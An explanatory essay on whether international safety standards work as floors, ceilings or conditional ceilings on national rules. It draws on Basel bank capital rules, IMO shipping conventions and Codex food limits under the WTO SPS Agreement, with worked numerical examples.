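# International standards as floors or ceilings on national safety rules

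## What floors and ceilings are

An international standard is a common rule or recommendation that a body with members from many countries adopts for governments to use in their own law. Such standards cover how much capital a bank must hold, how much pesticide may remain on a crop and what life-saving equipment a ship must carry. Countries differ in how much safety they want and can afford, so for almost any standard, some governments would have chosen a weaker one and others a stricter one. This raises the questions of whether a country may do less than the standard sets out and whether it may do more. Regulators in banking, food and shipping have dealt with these questions for decades and have reached different answers. Governments that want an international standard for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same questions.

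Let n be the stringency of a national rule, meaning how much it demands of those it binds, and let s be the stringency of the international standard. Higher values are stricter, even though stricter rules sometimes have lower figures in legal texts. For example, when a country lowers its limit for a pesticide residue, its rule becomes stricter and n rises.

| Arrangement | May a country do less? | May it do more? | In symbols |
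|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | No | Yes | n ≥ s |
| Ceiling | Yes | No | n ≤ s |
| Full harmonisation | No | No | n = s |
| Mere guidance | Yes | Yes | any n |

A floor is a level of protection that a country may exceed but not go below. A ceiling is a level that it may not exceed. Full harmonisation sets the floor and ceiling at the same level, so a country may neither weaken nor strengthen the rule. If a standard is only guidance, a country may depart from it in either direction.

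Suppose an international standard sets a residue limit for food of 0.05 milligrams per kilogram, but one country wants a stricter limit of 0.01 and another wants a looser limit of 0.1. If the standard is a floor, the first country can use its stricter limit, and the second has to tighten its limit to 0.05. If the standard is a ceiling, the second country can keep its looser limit, but the first has to admit food that its own regulators would have rejected. Full harmonisation would require both countries to adopt 0.05, while guidance would let each use the limit it prefers. Governments that agree on 0.05 have therefore agreed on very little until they settle whether a country may set a stricter or looser limit.

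A standard can also be a conditional ceiling, which means that a country may set a stricter rule only if it meets a stated test, such as providing a scientific justification. The country does not have to justify the strictness of a rule that stays at or below the standard's level.

How tightly a conditional ceiling binds depends almost entirely on the test a government must meet to exceed it. If any reason is accepted, the standard is guidance with a paperwork requirement, and if none is, it is an unconditional ceiling. Between these extremes, much depends on what evidence the government needs and whether it must produce any before another country complains.

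A conditional ceiling also allows a country to do less than s. To prevent that, treaty drafters would have to add an explicit floor, so that every country had to reach s and any country that exceeded it had to explain why.

### Three standard-setters and a trade organisation

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the global standards for prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep banks solvent. It has 45 members, all central banks or bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions. Its current package, Basel III, is a response to the financial crisis of 2007–09.

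The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the United Nations agency responsible for the safety and security of shipping and for preventing pollution from ships. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, governments adopted the IMO's founding convention in Geneva in 1948, the organization first met in January 1959, and it now has 176 member states.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission adopts standards, guidelines and codes of practice on the safety and quality of food. Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, set it up and supply its scientific advice. The Commission has 189 members, made up of 188 countries and the European Union, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Who we are*.

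The World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995, administers the treaties that govern most international trade and handles disputes between governments over them. It does not write food or product standards, but two of its agreements limit the standards that countries may set. The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) covers rules on food safety and animal and plant health that affect trade, and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers most other product rules.

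### Where the effect comes from

FoodNavigator's *Codex Alimentarius* (2025) explains that Codex texts are voluntary guidance until a country writes them into law, as many have done with HACCP, the Codex text on food safety management. Food Safety News' *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve* (2025) lists the texts' voluntary nature and a lack of local capacity to put them into practice among the barriers to their uptake.

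Codex standards get their legal weight from a separate treaty, the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, which names the Codex Commission as the source of international standards for food safety. National measures that conform to those standards enjoy a presumption of consistency, meaning they count as lawful unless a challenger shows otherwise. A country that wants a higher level of protection needs a scientific basis for it. Codex Alimentarius' *Trade* also traces the organisation's position as the benchmark for food safety in trade law to this agreement.

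Codex standards had a different effect under an earlier treaty, the 1979 Standards Code, which was the forerunner of today's TBT Agreement. According to the WTO secretariat's public booklet *Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (2014), governments that signed the code agreed to use standards such as those of Codex except when they considered that these would not adequately protect health, so much depended on each government's own opinion. By the end of 1994, only the European Union, eight countries that later joined it and 26 others had signed. The SPS Agreement then took effect for all WTO members, and a government that wanted to go beyond Codex needed scientific evidence. This changed Codex standards from something close to guidance into a conditional ceiling, without requiring any change to the residue limits themselves.

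The effect varies even within Codex. Its limits on residues, additives and contaminants fall under the SPS Agreement. Its standards on quality, nutrition and labelling fall under the TBT Agreement, which also lets a government justify its own rule on technological or geographical grounds. The legal scholars Marceau and Trachtman describe the general technique as incorporation by reference, in which the WTO agreements take in norms written by other bodies. The text of a standard can therefore be a poor guide to its force, because governments negotiating elsewhere may attach legal consequences to it years after a committee wrote it as a recommendation.

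Shipping law uses the same technique. IMO conventions bind the states that join them. One of these, the Safety of Life at Sea convention of 1974 (SOLAS), sets minimum standards for building, equipping and running merchant ships, according to LegaCarta's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) 1974*. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adds duties that refer to "generally accepted" international rules and depend on the state's relation to the ship. A flag state, where a ship is registered, must make sure the ship follows those rules, according to Heidar's *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* (2026). A coastal state, whose waters the ship is only passing through, generally may not impose stricter design or equipment rules on a foreign ship.

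### Binding in law and binding by expectation

A standard can also put pressure on governments without legally binding them. The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that the Committee's decisions have no legal force. Members instead commit to putting its standards into domestic rules by an agreed date, and those rules bind the banks. The standards are minimums, so members may set stricter rules.

Since 2012, the Basel Committee has checked whether members keep this commitment through its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, as its *Basel III* describes. The programme tracks whether members adopt the standards on time and compares their domestic regulations with the agreed minimum to find material gaps. Reviewers also check whether banks in different jurisdictions calculate their capital ratios in the same way. A member that falls short receives an unfavourable assessment from its peers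 but is not taken to court.

Expectation of this kind can lead many countries to adopt a standard. According to the Basel Committee's own history, its first capital accord, of 1988, eventually took effect in virtually all countries with active international banks, including non-members that had made no commitment to it. Codex has had UN backing and a far larger membership, yet its users still complain about the uptake of its standards. A standard's effect therefore depends not only on whether it is formally voluntary, but also on whether anyone checks compliance and whether banks or exporters lose business when their country falls short.

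The Committee also issues "sound practices", which describe what supervisors already do, and it only encourages members to compare these with their own methods. Its standards are floors but its sound practices are guidance, so the label applies to the instrument rather than the organisation that issues it.

With both distinctions in hand, the main instruments of the three standard-setters fit into the table as follows.

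| Standard | May a country do less? | May it do more? | Arrangement | Source of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel capital standards | No, by expectation | Yes | Floor | Members' commitments to the Committee |
| IMO ship safety rules, for a flag state | No, in law | Yes | Floor | IMO conventions and the law of the sea |
| IMO ship safety rules, for a coastal state | Yes | Generally no, for the design and equipment of foreign ships | Ceiling | Law of the sea |
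| Codex food safety standards | Yes | Only with a scientific basis | Conditional ceiling | SPS Agreement |

The single scale for n is a simplification. A country's bank rules may be tougher than Basel's on one kind of loan and weaker on another, which makes it unclear which side of s the country is on. Both regimes address this by looking at results. Basel Committee members that cannot copy a standard word for word should aim for an equivalent outcome, and the SPS test applies to measures that "result in a higher level" of protection. In hard cases, someone therefore has to judge what a rule achieves to determine whether it is stricter.

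### Why Codex is not a floor

Countries that go beyond a Codex standard must explain why, but countries with weaker food rules are not obliged to raise them. The preamble to the SPS Agreement supports common standards "without requiring Members to change their appropriate level of protection", meaning the level of safety each member chooses for its own territory. The WTO secretariat adds that international standards are often so stringent that many countries have trouble implementing them. If Codex were a floor, those countries would be in breach. The secretariat treats their trouble as a practical problem, and writes that countries need not accept the standards "as a floor or ceiling".

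Under the SPS Agreement, members "shall base" their measures on international standards where these exist, which on its face covers lax measures as well as strict ones. But the agreement's procedures are directed at strict ones. A member can demand an explanation for a foreign measure if it believes the measure is holding back its exports, which a lax import rule does not do. When members report to the WTO that they do not apply a standard to imports, they must explain why and say, in particular, whether they consider the standard not stringent enough. Trading partners therefore have little reason to bring a case against a government with weak food rules, though its own consumers may complain.

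The secretariat also denies, in the same phrase, that Codex is a ceiling. That is fair if "ceiling" means a level that no country may exceed. But according to the same answer in the booklet, a government with stricter rules may have to justify them with scientific evidence and a risk analysis if the difference leads to a trade dispute. A standard that countries may exceed on this condition is a "conditional ceiling".

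### Three positions

People who favour floors usually have different worries from people who favour ceilings. Those who worry about lax rules in other countries hold that international standards should be minimums. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* gives the reasoning for banks, which is that minimum harmonisation protects banks under adequate rules from being put at a disadvantage by competitors from more permissive places. On this view, a country that sets stricter rules harms nobody, and the international body should not ask it why.

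Trade officials have reason to doubt that last step. A safety rule can keep out foreign goods as effectively as a tariff, and its technical detail makes the motive hard to see. This concern leads to a second position, that governments should have to justify stricter rules. *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization's Agreement* presents the SPS Agreement as a guard against the protectionist misuse of health rules that still leaves governments room to put health ahead of trade. But an honest government may want more protection before the science can show that it is needed.

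The third position is that the limit should depend on a state's role. A ship may cross the waters of half a dozen countries on one voyage, and it cannot change its hull at each border. A state can sensibly demand more of ships on its own register, while the states along the route apply the common rules. This arrangement relies heavily on the flag state, and Heidar acknowledges the charge that "flags of convenience", registries open to foreign-controlled ships, undermine compliance with safety, labour and environmental standards.

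## The case for minimum standards that countries may exceed

Bank supervisors developed the fullest case for floors from experience. In 1974 the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank, helped disrupt international currency and banking markets, and the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10) countries founded the Basel Committee at the end of that year. Supervisors had a second worry in the early 1980s, when Latin American governments were struggling to repay their debts. According to the Committee's history, the capital ratios of the main international banks were falling as the risks grew.

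A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners have put in or left in, mostly through shares and retained profits. Losses on bad loans reduce capital first, so depositors and other creditors are safer when the bank has more of it. But capital costs a bank more than borrowed money does, according to *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Banks therefore tend to want less capital than their supervisors do.

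### Weak banks and lenient rules abroad

A failing bank can hurt banks in other countries because banks lend to one another on a very large scale. Their foreign claims passed $37 trillion in mid-2025, according to *Just get it done* (Esho, 2025), a speech by the Basel Committee's Secretary General. Banks can also be exposed without lending to each other. McDonough (1998), then the Committee's chairman, recalled in *Issues for the Basle Accord* that American banks had little direct exposure to Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995, but were exposed through the arrangements for clearing and settling trades. A government setting capital rules has less reason to count losses abroad than losses to its own depositors and taxpayers, so its rules may be weaker than its neighbours would like.

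Lenient rules also help banks win business. Suppose shareholders expect a return of 15% and banks can borrow at 8%. A bank that must fund 8% of each loan with shareholders' capital pays an average of 8.56% for its money, while a rival that needs only 4% pays 8.28%. On a loan of $100 million, the rival can charge $280,000 a year less and still give its shareholders the return they expect.

McDonough describes downward pressure on bank capital standards in the 1980s. Large banks were expanding abroad and cutting their margins to win market share, and neither their income nor their capital kept pace. Some countries saw little need for high capital ratios, because the state stood behind the banks or because people believed the banks had hidden reserves. Others set high minimums and enforced them. Even supervisors who tried to keep up their traditional discipline "found it difficult to resist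 completely" the pressure.

When Congress agreed to put $8.4 billion into the International Monetary Fund during the debt crisis, it demanded higher capital requirements for American banks in return. According to the Cato Institute, the banks objected because they already faced tough foreign competition, particularly from Japan. Ortino, in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance*, calls the general problem "competition in laxity".

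Stricter rules do not cause the same trouble. A strict country's banks are safer to deal with, and if their higher costs drive customers away, foreign banks gain those customers. Hernández de Cos heads the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee. In *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks* (2026), he says that countries "can, and should, go beyond that baseline" where their own banks carry additional risks.

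The argument about competition is weaker than the one about spillovers. Hernández de Cos himself cites evidence that banks' cost of capital fell after Basel III, and fell most at banks that had started with little capital. If investors charge safer banks less, the $280,000 advantage shrinks and a strict country has less to fear from lenient ones. But he also cites studies in which banks under stricter requirements cut their lending, at least for a while. Other banks and non-bank lenders filled some of the gap, so some business does move, along with some of the risk.

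### The 1988 Accord

In July 1988, the Basel Committee published a common minimum for bank capital in *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*. Banks had until the end of 1992 to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, which are calculated by multiplying each asset by a weight that reflects its riskiness. A $100 million loan with a weight of 100% counts in full and needs $8 million of capital, while one with a weight of 20% counts as $20 million and needs $1.6 million.

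The Accord had two stated aims, a sounder international banking system and less "competitive inequality" between banks from different countries. The Committee described the agreed levels as minimums for internationally active banks and left national authorities free to set higher ones, even though the second aim could have supported full harmonisation, since identical requirements would remove the inequality altogether. This freedom was hardly controversial. In its proposals of December 1987, held in the archive of the FDIC, a US bank regulator, the Committee had written that authorities would "of course" have it.

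A floor also made it easier to agree. One member country thought only core capital, meaning shares and disclosed reserves, should count towards the ratio. The others wanted to include weaker forms, such as some long-term debt. The Accord allowed each authority to leave those forms out, so the dissenting country could apply its own definition at home and keep pressing for a change. The Committee handled a dispute over banks' holdings of each other's capital similarly. It declined to make every bank deduct such holdings from its own capital, but let any supervisor who thought them dangerous require the deduction.

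Under full harmonisation, the strict countries would have had to win these arguments or give up their own rules. With a floor, they could sign and keep those rules. This matters a good deal in a body that decides by consensus.

The same consensus can leave the floor too low. Ortino argues that Committee members want to protect their own banks as well as financial stability, and that the resulting compromises are often weak. He thinks capital requirements before the 2007–08 crisis were far too low and that the Basel standards helped cause the crisis. This criticism makes the freedom to exceed the Committee's standards more valuable, because a country that thinks the common level is too low can raise its own requirements without waiting for everyone else to agree.

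By September 1993 the Committee could confirm that G10 banks with substantial international business met the Accord's minimum. Quillin reports that over 100 countries had implemented the Accord by the late 1990s. For some countries it changed little. According to *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, the Bank of England found that British banks already met the 8% ratio, and the Bank went on setting a separate, confidential ratio for each of them.

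The record on fair competition is poorer. Japanese banks had used cheap funding to capture more than a third of international lending, and *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) tests whether the Accord removed that advantage. Shareholders in Japanese banks gained 31.63%, while the effect on shareholders elsewhere was not significant, which suggests that the advantage survived. A capital minimum addresses only one of the reasons a bank's funding may be cheap.

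Countries with stricter rules have since used negotiations to raise the minimum standards towards their own. According to GAO, one of the two main US priorities for the final Basel III standards was to bring certain requirements for foreign banks closer to the corresponding US requirements.

### The terms of the Charter

Under section 12 of its Charter, the Basel Committee expects its members and their internationally active banks to implement its standards in full, but members "may decide to go beyond them". The section sets no test for doing so and does not require a member to produce evidence, notify the others or submit its stricter rule for approval.

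Under section 3, the Committee's decisions have no legal force, so compliance depends on the commitments that members make in section 5. Members promise to apply the standards on time, undergo peer reviews, and promote global financial stability, "not solely national interests". Ortino points out that without a legal penalty, domestic interests can more easily get their way when governments write the rules.

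### What holds the floor up

The Basel Committee relies on publicity rather than law to get countries to meet its standards. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the procedure for peer reviews. The country first assesses itself. A team of experts from other authorities then compares the country's rules with the standard line by line, with two people checking each area. Where the team finds a weaker rule, it estimates how much difference the weakness makes, using data from a sample of banks. The sample normally holds at least 60% of the relevant banking assets. The country can comment on the draft but is not supposed to negotiate the result.

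The published report carries one of four grades:

| Grade | Combined effect of the shortfalls on financial stability or fair competition |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant ("materially non-compliant" until 2025) | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

Even large economies can get poor ratings from the Basel Committee. In December 2014 the Committee rated the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant" (GlobalCapital, *Regulator Says EU Messed Up Capital Rules*). The United Kingdom did better in December 2025, when reviewers found its rules on stable funding and large exposures "largely compliant", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). For the round now under way, the Committee's *RCAP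 assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* lists reports on the leverage ratio, a capital requirement that ignores risk weights. They are due for six countries in late 2026 and for China, the EU, Indonesia and the United States in the second quarter of 2027.

The rest of the pressure comes from investors. Esho points out that once the Committee has published a country's shortfalls, investors can allow for them when they compare banks. In the 1990s, McDonough noticed that market analysts and rating agencies started from the Basel ratio and generally assumed that a bank's actual ratio should be well above it. According to Hernández de Cos's figures, large international banks now hold common equity, the strongest form of capital, equal to 14.3% of their risk-weighted assets on average. That is about twice the basic Basel requirement, though extra national and international requirements explain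 part of the gap.

This process is slow and leaves gaps. Members began to apply the last part of Basel III in January 2023. Nearly three years later, by Esho's count, its rules on credit and operational risk were in force in just over 80% of member jurisdictions. The reviewers also assess only the content of the rules, not whether banks obey them. Ortino reports that many academics and regulators consider enforcement, rather than the drafting of standards, the Committee's biggest failing.

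### Three extra percentage points

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee requires common equity of at least 4.5% of that amount and adds a capital conservation buffer of 2.5%. The bank's home country decides that this is too little and adds three percentage points.

| Requirement | Share of risk-weighted assets | Common equity |
|---|---|---|
| Basel minimum | 4.5% | $4.5 billion |
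| Conservation buffer | 2.5% | $2.5 billion |
| Basel total | 7% | $7 billion |
| National addition | 3% | $3 billion |
| National total | 10% | $10 billion |

A bank must meet the minimum at all times. It may dip into the buffer and stay open, but it then has to hold back part of its earnings instead of paying them out as dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. With $6 billion of common equity, our bank would have to keep at least 60% of its earnings under the Basel rules. With $8 billion, it would face no Basel restrictions on these payouts but would still be $2 billion short of its home country's standard.

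The Basel arrangements, including the Charter, do not require the country to explain the extra $3 billion to anyone. The Committee instructs its reviewers to identify stricter rules "without further evaluation" and to treat them as compliant. Supplying data on these rules is optional, and the review report only lists them in an annex. The country's banks may well complain about gold-plating, a critical term for rules above the international minimum, but that is a matter for domestic politics.

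If a country instead required 6%, or $1 billion less than the Basel total, reviewers would record a deviation, ask for bank data to measure it, consider whether it could matter more in future, and lower the grade if the effect were large enough. The Committee would not let the country offset the deviation with tougher rules in other areas. American bankers resent this, and the ABA Banking Journal complains that US rules get no credit for exceeding Basel elsewhere.

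Sweden has done something close to the worked example, using the freedom a floor gives countries to act early as well as set higher requirements. Lyngen (2012) cites a Swedish central bank announcement of a 10% capital requirement from January 2013, rising to 12% from January 2015. Both figures were above the Basel III level, and both dates fell before the Committee's timetable for phasing in the conservation buffer, which ran from 2016 to the end of 2018.

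### When other countries must honour a stricter rule

If a country raises requirements for its own banks, foreign banks may take over the lending. Basel III addresses this problem for one requirement, the countercyclical buffer. National authorities can impose the buffer when credit is growing dangerously fast, so that banks build up capital during the boom and can draw on it in the bust. The standard range is zero to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets.

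To stop foreign lenders from undercutting local ones, Committee members agreed to honour each other's buffers, an arrangement called reciprocity. If country H raises its buffer, supervisors in other member countries must apply H's rate to their own banks' lending there. Each bank's overall rate is a weighted average:

b = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

Here c is the buffer rate in each country where the bank lends to private borrowers, and w is that country's share of the bank's total capital charge for such lending.

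H may set a buffer above 2.5% if it thinks the boom is bad enough, but other members have to honour it only up to 2.5%. Above that level, home authorities "may, but are not required to" follow H, according to the version of the Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* (a chapter of the Basel Framework) that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Suppose country H sets a capital buffer of 4%. A bank based elsewhere has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, with a 40% weight on H and the rest of its lending in countries with a zero rate. Its home supervisor need only count H's buffer as 2.5%, which gives an overall rate of 0.4 × 2.5% = 1%, or $1 billion. Counting the full 4% would raise the rate to 1.6%, or $1.6 billion. The home supervisor decides whether to require the extra $600 million. If it doesn't, a bank that lends only in H and must meet the full 4% faces a higher requirement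 than its foreign competitor on the same kind of loan.

To narrow the gap, H can apply its buffer directly to a foreign bank's subsidiary, a separate company within its territory, though this does not cover loans that the parent makes from abroad. It can also ask other authorities to cooperate voluntarily. Members have no duty to apply buffers aimed at a single sector, such as mortgages, or buffers set by countries outside the Committee. If H gives banks less than 12 months' notice of an increase, foreign supervisors should try to apply it by the same date, but they may take the full 12 months.

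A country's right to exceed a standard therefore doesn't oblige others to honour the excess. Country H can raise its capital requirement to 4% without anyone's permission, but other supervisors have to match it only up to 2.5%. Without a limit like this, one country could set capital requirements for every other country's banks at any level it chose.

The European Union has added its own procedure. A member state can ask the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, to recommend that other member states honour certain national measures. According to the Central Bank of Malta, an authority that declines must explain its reasons to the Board. This differs from a conditional ceiling, under which the stricter country has to justify itself.

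### Why banking suits a floor

Supervisors make these arguments about internationally active banks, the firms that the Basel standards cover. Hernández de Cos sees it as a merit of the framework that countries can use simpler rules for other banks. This fits the spillover argument, since the failure of a small local lender rarely endangers banks abroad. The standards' limited scope also leaves part of the financial system outside the floor. He warns that since the crisis, governments have strengthened the rules for non-bank finance much less than those for banks, and that risks may have moved to non-banks.

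Bank supervisors also have unusual power over the firms they regulate, because a bank generally needs a licence. Britain's Banking Act of 1979, for example, required every deposit-taking institution to obtain authorisation from the Bank of England. This kind of control also covers the offices that banks open abroad. In the United States, GAO explains, the Federal Reserve supervises the American operations of foreign banking groups. Such authorities also negotiate the Basel standards, so many of the officials who agree the standards then apply them at home.

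Licensing also affects who bears the cost of a stricter rule. When a country raises its bank capital requirement by three percentage points, most of the burden falls on banks it already supervises, and foreign competitors may benefit. When a country tightens its limit for a pesticide residue, it turns away crops from foreign farmers it does not supervise, and their governments have good reason to ask for a justification.

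## The case for asking countries to justify stricter rules

Farmers who lose a market because another country tightens its food rules cannot vote that country's government out. Until 1995, their own governments had few legal grounds to complain. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods from 1948, chiefly prohibited discrimination. A country had to treat all foreign suppliers alike and treat imports no worse than domestic goods, unless a measure was "necessary" to protect health. Sykes (2002) points out in *Domestic Regulation, Sovereignty, and Scientific Evidence Requirements* that regulators could otherwise set whatever rules they wished, even if those rules cost foreign producers far more than domestic producers.

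The European ban on growth hormones in cattle applied to European and foreign ranchers alike, but ranchers in the United States and Canada used the hormones widely. To keep selling to Europe, an American meat packer had to find ranchers who would raise part of their herds without hormones, and then prove this to European officials. For a packer with modest European sales, doing so could easily cost more than those sales earned. Sykes reports that US exports of about $100 million a year initially fell to zero.

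Bryant (2019) writes in *The Sanitary and Phytosanitary Agreement* that countries used import standards to restrict trade unfairly. American farm exporters therefore insisted on new rules in the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations of 1986–94 that created the WTO.

### How a health rule can protect domestic producers

Stanton, who had chaired the working group on these rules, wrote in *Understanding the GATT agreement on the application of sanitary and phytosanitary measures* that producers would probably press harder for protection as other trade barriers came down. A government that has promised to cut its tariff on tomatoes can no longer use the tariff to please its growers, but it can tighten the residue limit for a pesticide that only foreign growers use.

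*Assessing the economic impacts of stronger alignment of production standards*, a 2026 study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, models the effects of cutting EU residue limits for 18 hazardous pesticides, all banned on the EU's own farms, to the lowest level that laboratories can reliably measure. In every scenario, imports fell, EU production rose and consumers paid more. If the affected trade stopped altogether, total agricultural imports fell by 41%. If exporters adapted, imports fell by 8% or 0.4%, depending on how much adapting cost them and how widely they used the pesticides. European crop farmers gained, while livestock output shrank.

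EU governments agreed a negotiating position on such "technical zero" limits in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026). Two months earlier, agriculture ministers and officials from across the Americas had adopted a resolution expressing concern about the limits at a meeting of the Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture (IICA). IICA (2026) reports that the limits could affect US exports worth more than $5.4 billion a year, and that bananas, coffee and cocoa are among the crops most at risk. These governments speak for exporters, so their claim that the limits lack a scientific basis is not neutral. But the EU's stated objective is to keep pesticides it has banned from returning through imports, which is a separate issue from whether the residues would harm anyone who ate them.

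A rule meant to protect health and a protectionist one can have identical effects on trade, so a country's trading partners cannot identify the motive from trade figures. Sykes explains that scientific evidence helps because, if a rule restricts trade and nobody can point to a danger or to any reduction in danger, it is reasonable to suspect that the rule had another purpose. The legal scholar Howard Chang (2004) argues that the risk of protectionism is most acute when domestic industries promote or sustain fears about imported products. Voters may then want a ban that the industry has encouraged, and the government may be sincere in adopting it. A search for bad faith in the ministry would find nothing, but a risk assessment could still show that the fear had little basis.

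### Why poorer exporters pay most

Much of the cost of meeting a foreign rule is the same for a small exporter as for a large one. If testing and record-keeping cost $20,000 a year for each market with its own limit, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that sells $10 million of fruit there, but 20% for a cooperative that sells $100,000. An exporter selling to five markets with different limits may need five testing programmes, whereas a common limit might require only one.

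Exporters may also have to change how they farm. The JRC found that replacing the fungicide cyproconazole with EU-approved alternatives could raise production costs by 20–40%. IICA expects small farmers to suffer most because they are the least prepared for rapid changes in pest control. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025*, studies typically find that health and technical rules have negative effects on developing countries.

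Poorer countries are also weaker in negotiations. Stanton notes that governments usually apply food requirements bilaterally, and that without common rules a developing country is at a political and technical disadvantage in challenging a restriction. A duty to give reasons helps such a country because it applies regardless of the size of the two economies. Griffin writes in *History of the Development of the SPS Agreement* that developing countries in the Uruguay Round argued for international harmonisation to stop rich countries from imposing arbitrarily strict standards.

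A weakness of this argument is that the common standard may itself favor rich countries. According to the World Bank's *International Standards Proliferate, Reshaping Global Economy* (2025), international standards greatly benefit the wealthy nations and multinational companies that set them and leave many developing countries out. Down To Earth's *Global standards drive trade but widen gap between rich and poor countries* reports that developing countries have minimal representation in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Nearly every country is a member of Codex, but a poor country still benefits from a single limit only if its farmers can meet it.

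### What changed in 1995

The founders of Codex expected food to move freely once every country had adopted the same standards, as Codex Alimentarius recounts. But until 1995, even governments that had signed the 1979 Standards Code could set aside a Codex limit they thought too weak, and Sykes notes that the code did not require scientific evidence.

The Uruguay Round might have replaced this with a plain ceiling. Griffin recounts that by November 1990 the negotiators agreed that health rules should not be disguised trade barriers, but still disagreed about whether, or when, a country could set stricter rules than the international standard. After the talks deadlocked, GATT's director-general, Arthur Dunkel, issued a revised text that allowed stricter national rules and kept economic considerations out of food safety risk assessments. The final SPS Agreement largely followed Dunkel's text.

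From 1995, a country whose rule was stricter than a Codex limit might have to defend its science before a panel. Stanton explains that a losing country must carry out the panel's recommendations unless it appeals or the members agree by consensus to reject the report. GATT had sent only one food, animal or plant health dispute to a panel in 47 years, according to a 1998 guide by the WTO secretariat, reprinted in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025). In the SPS Agreement's first three years, governments lodged ten complaints.

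### The treaty step by step

The negotiators separated a country's goal, its appropriate level of protection, from the measure it uses to reach that goal, such as a residue limit, an inspection or a ban. According to the WTO text, many governments call the goal the "acceptable level of risk". A country chooses its own goal, and most of the treaty's duties concern the measure.

Under Article 2.2, a member may apply a measure only as far as necessary to protect health. The measure must rest on scientific principles, and the member may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence". The word "maintain" matters because a well-supported rule can lose its scientific support after a government adopts it.

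Article 3 of the SPS Agreement requires members to base their measures on international standards where they exist, unless the agreement provides otherwise (3.1). A measure that conforms to the standard is deemed necessary for health and presumed consistent with both the SPS Agreement and GATT (3.2). A member may seek more protection than the standard would give in two situations (3.3). The first is when it has a scientific justification, which a footnote defines as having examined the available science and determined that the standard is not sufficient for its chosen level of protection. The second is when the stricter measure follows from a level of protection that the member has set in accordance with Article 5. The rest of the agreement still applies in both situations, so on the text alone both require a risk assessment. WTO judges have since had to settle how the parts of Article 3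 relate to each other.

Article 5.1 requires members to base their measures on a risk assessment. For food, this means evaluating the potential for harm to health from an additive, contaminant, toxin or disease-causing organism. The treaty counts pesticide residues as contaminants. Members must take account of the available evidence, but they need not wait for the Codex Commission to do the work or agree with the result.

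The next two duties target disguised protectionism. Article 5.5 requires members to avoid arbitrary differences between the levels of protection they choose in different situations, if those differences lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Australia broke this rule. It banned uncooked salmon from various countries to keep out fish diseases, but Sykes reports that it left imports of live bait herring and ornamental fish unregulated, although they posed a greater danger to the salmon it was trying to protect. Under Article 5.6, a measure must not restrict trade more than its goal requires. A complaining country has to identify an alternative that is reasonably available, reaches the same level of protection and is significantly less restrictive.

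When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a member to act provisionally on the information it has, but the member must look for more and review the measure within a reasonable time. Article 5.8 gives an exporting country the right to demand an explanation of a measure that departs from the international standard, or of a measure on a subject that has no international standard.

### Setting a limit of 0.1 where Codex allows 0.5

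Suppose Codex allows 0.5 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of fruit, and a country wants to allow only 0.1. In animal tests, the highest daily dose that did no visible harm was 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The scientists who advise Codex divide this by a safety margin of 100 and accept a dose of 0.02. A toddler who weighs 10 kilograms and eats 0.4 kilograms of the fruit each day takes in a daily dose d, again per kilogram of body weight, of

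d = (0.4 × L) ÷ 10 = 0.04L

where L is the residue limit. At the Codex limit of 0.5, the dose is 0.02, exactly what the advisers accept.

The country wants a safety margin of 400, so it accepts a dose of only 0.005. The highest limit that achieves this is 0.125, which it rounds down to 0.1. Before it acts, it should have ready:

- a statement of its level of protection, here the dose of 0.005;
- a finding that the Codex limit falls short, since it allows a dose four times as high;
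- a risk assessment with a reason for the larger margin, such as a study in which young animals reacted to smaller doses than adults did;
- evidence that it treats comparable pesticides in a comparable way, including those its own farmers use;
- an answer to anyone who proposes a less restrictive rule.

On the last point, the country is in a fairly good position. An exporter could propose 0.125, but would have to show that the small difference from 0.1 significantly affected trade. If the country had chosen 0.01 instead, the exporter could point out that a limit more than ten times as high would reach the same goal.

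If the new limit could significantly affect trade, the country must also notify other members while it can still change the draft, and give them time to comment. On request, it should identify where the draft departs from Codex. If the study on young animals is only preliminary evidence, the country can adopt the 0.1 limit provisionally under Article 5.7, but it must then seek better evidence.

| Limit (mg/kg) | Toddler's dose | Presumption of consistency? | What the country needs |
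|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | No | Its own justification, with a risk assessment |
| 0.5 (Codex) | 0.02 | Yes | No separate justification for the limit |
| 1.0 | 0.04 | No | A risk assessment in principle, but exporters have little reason to ask for it |

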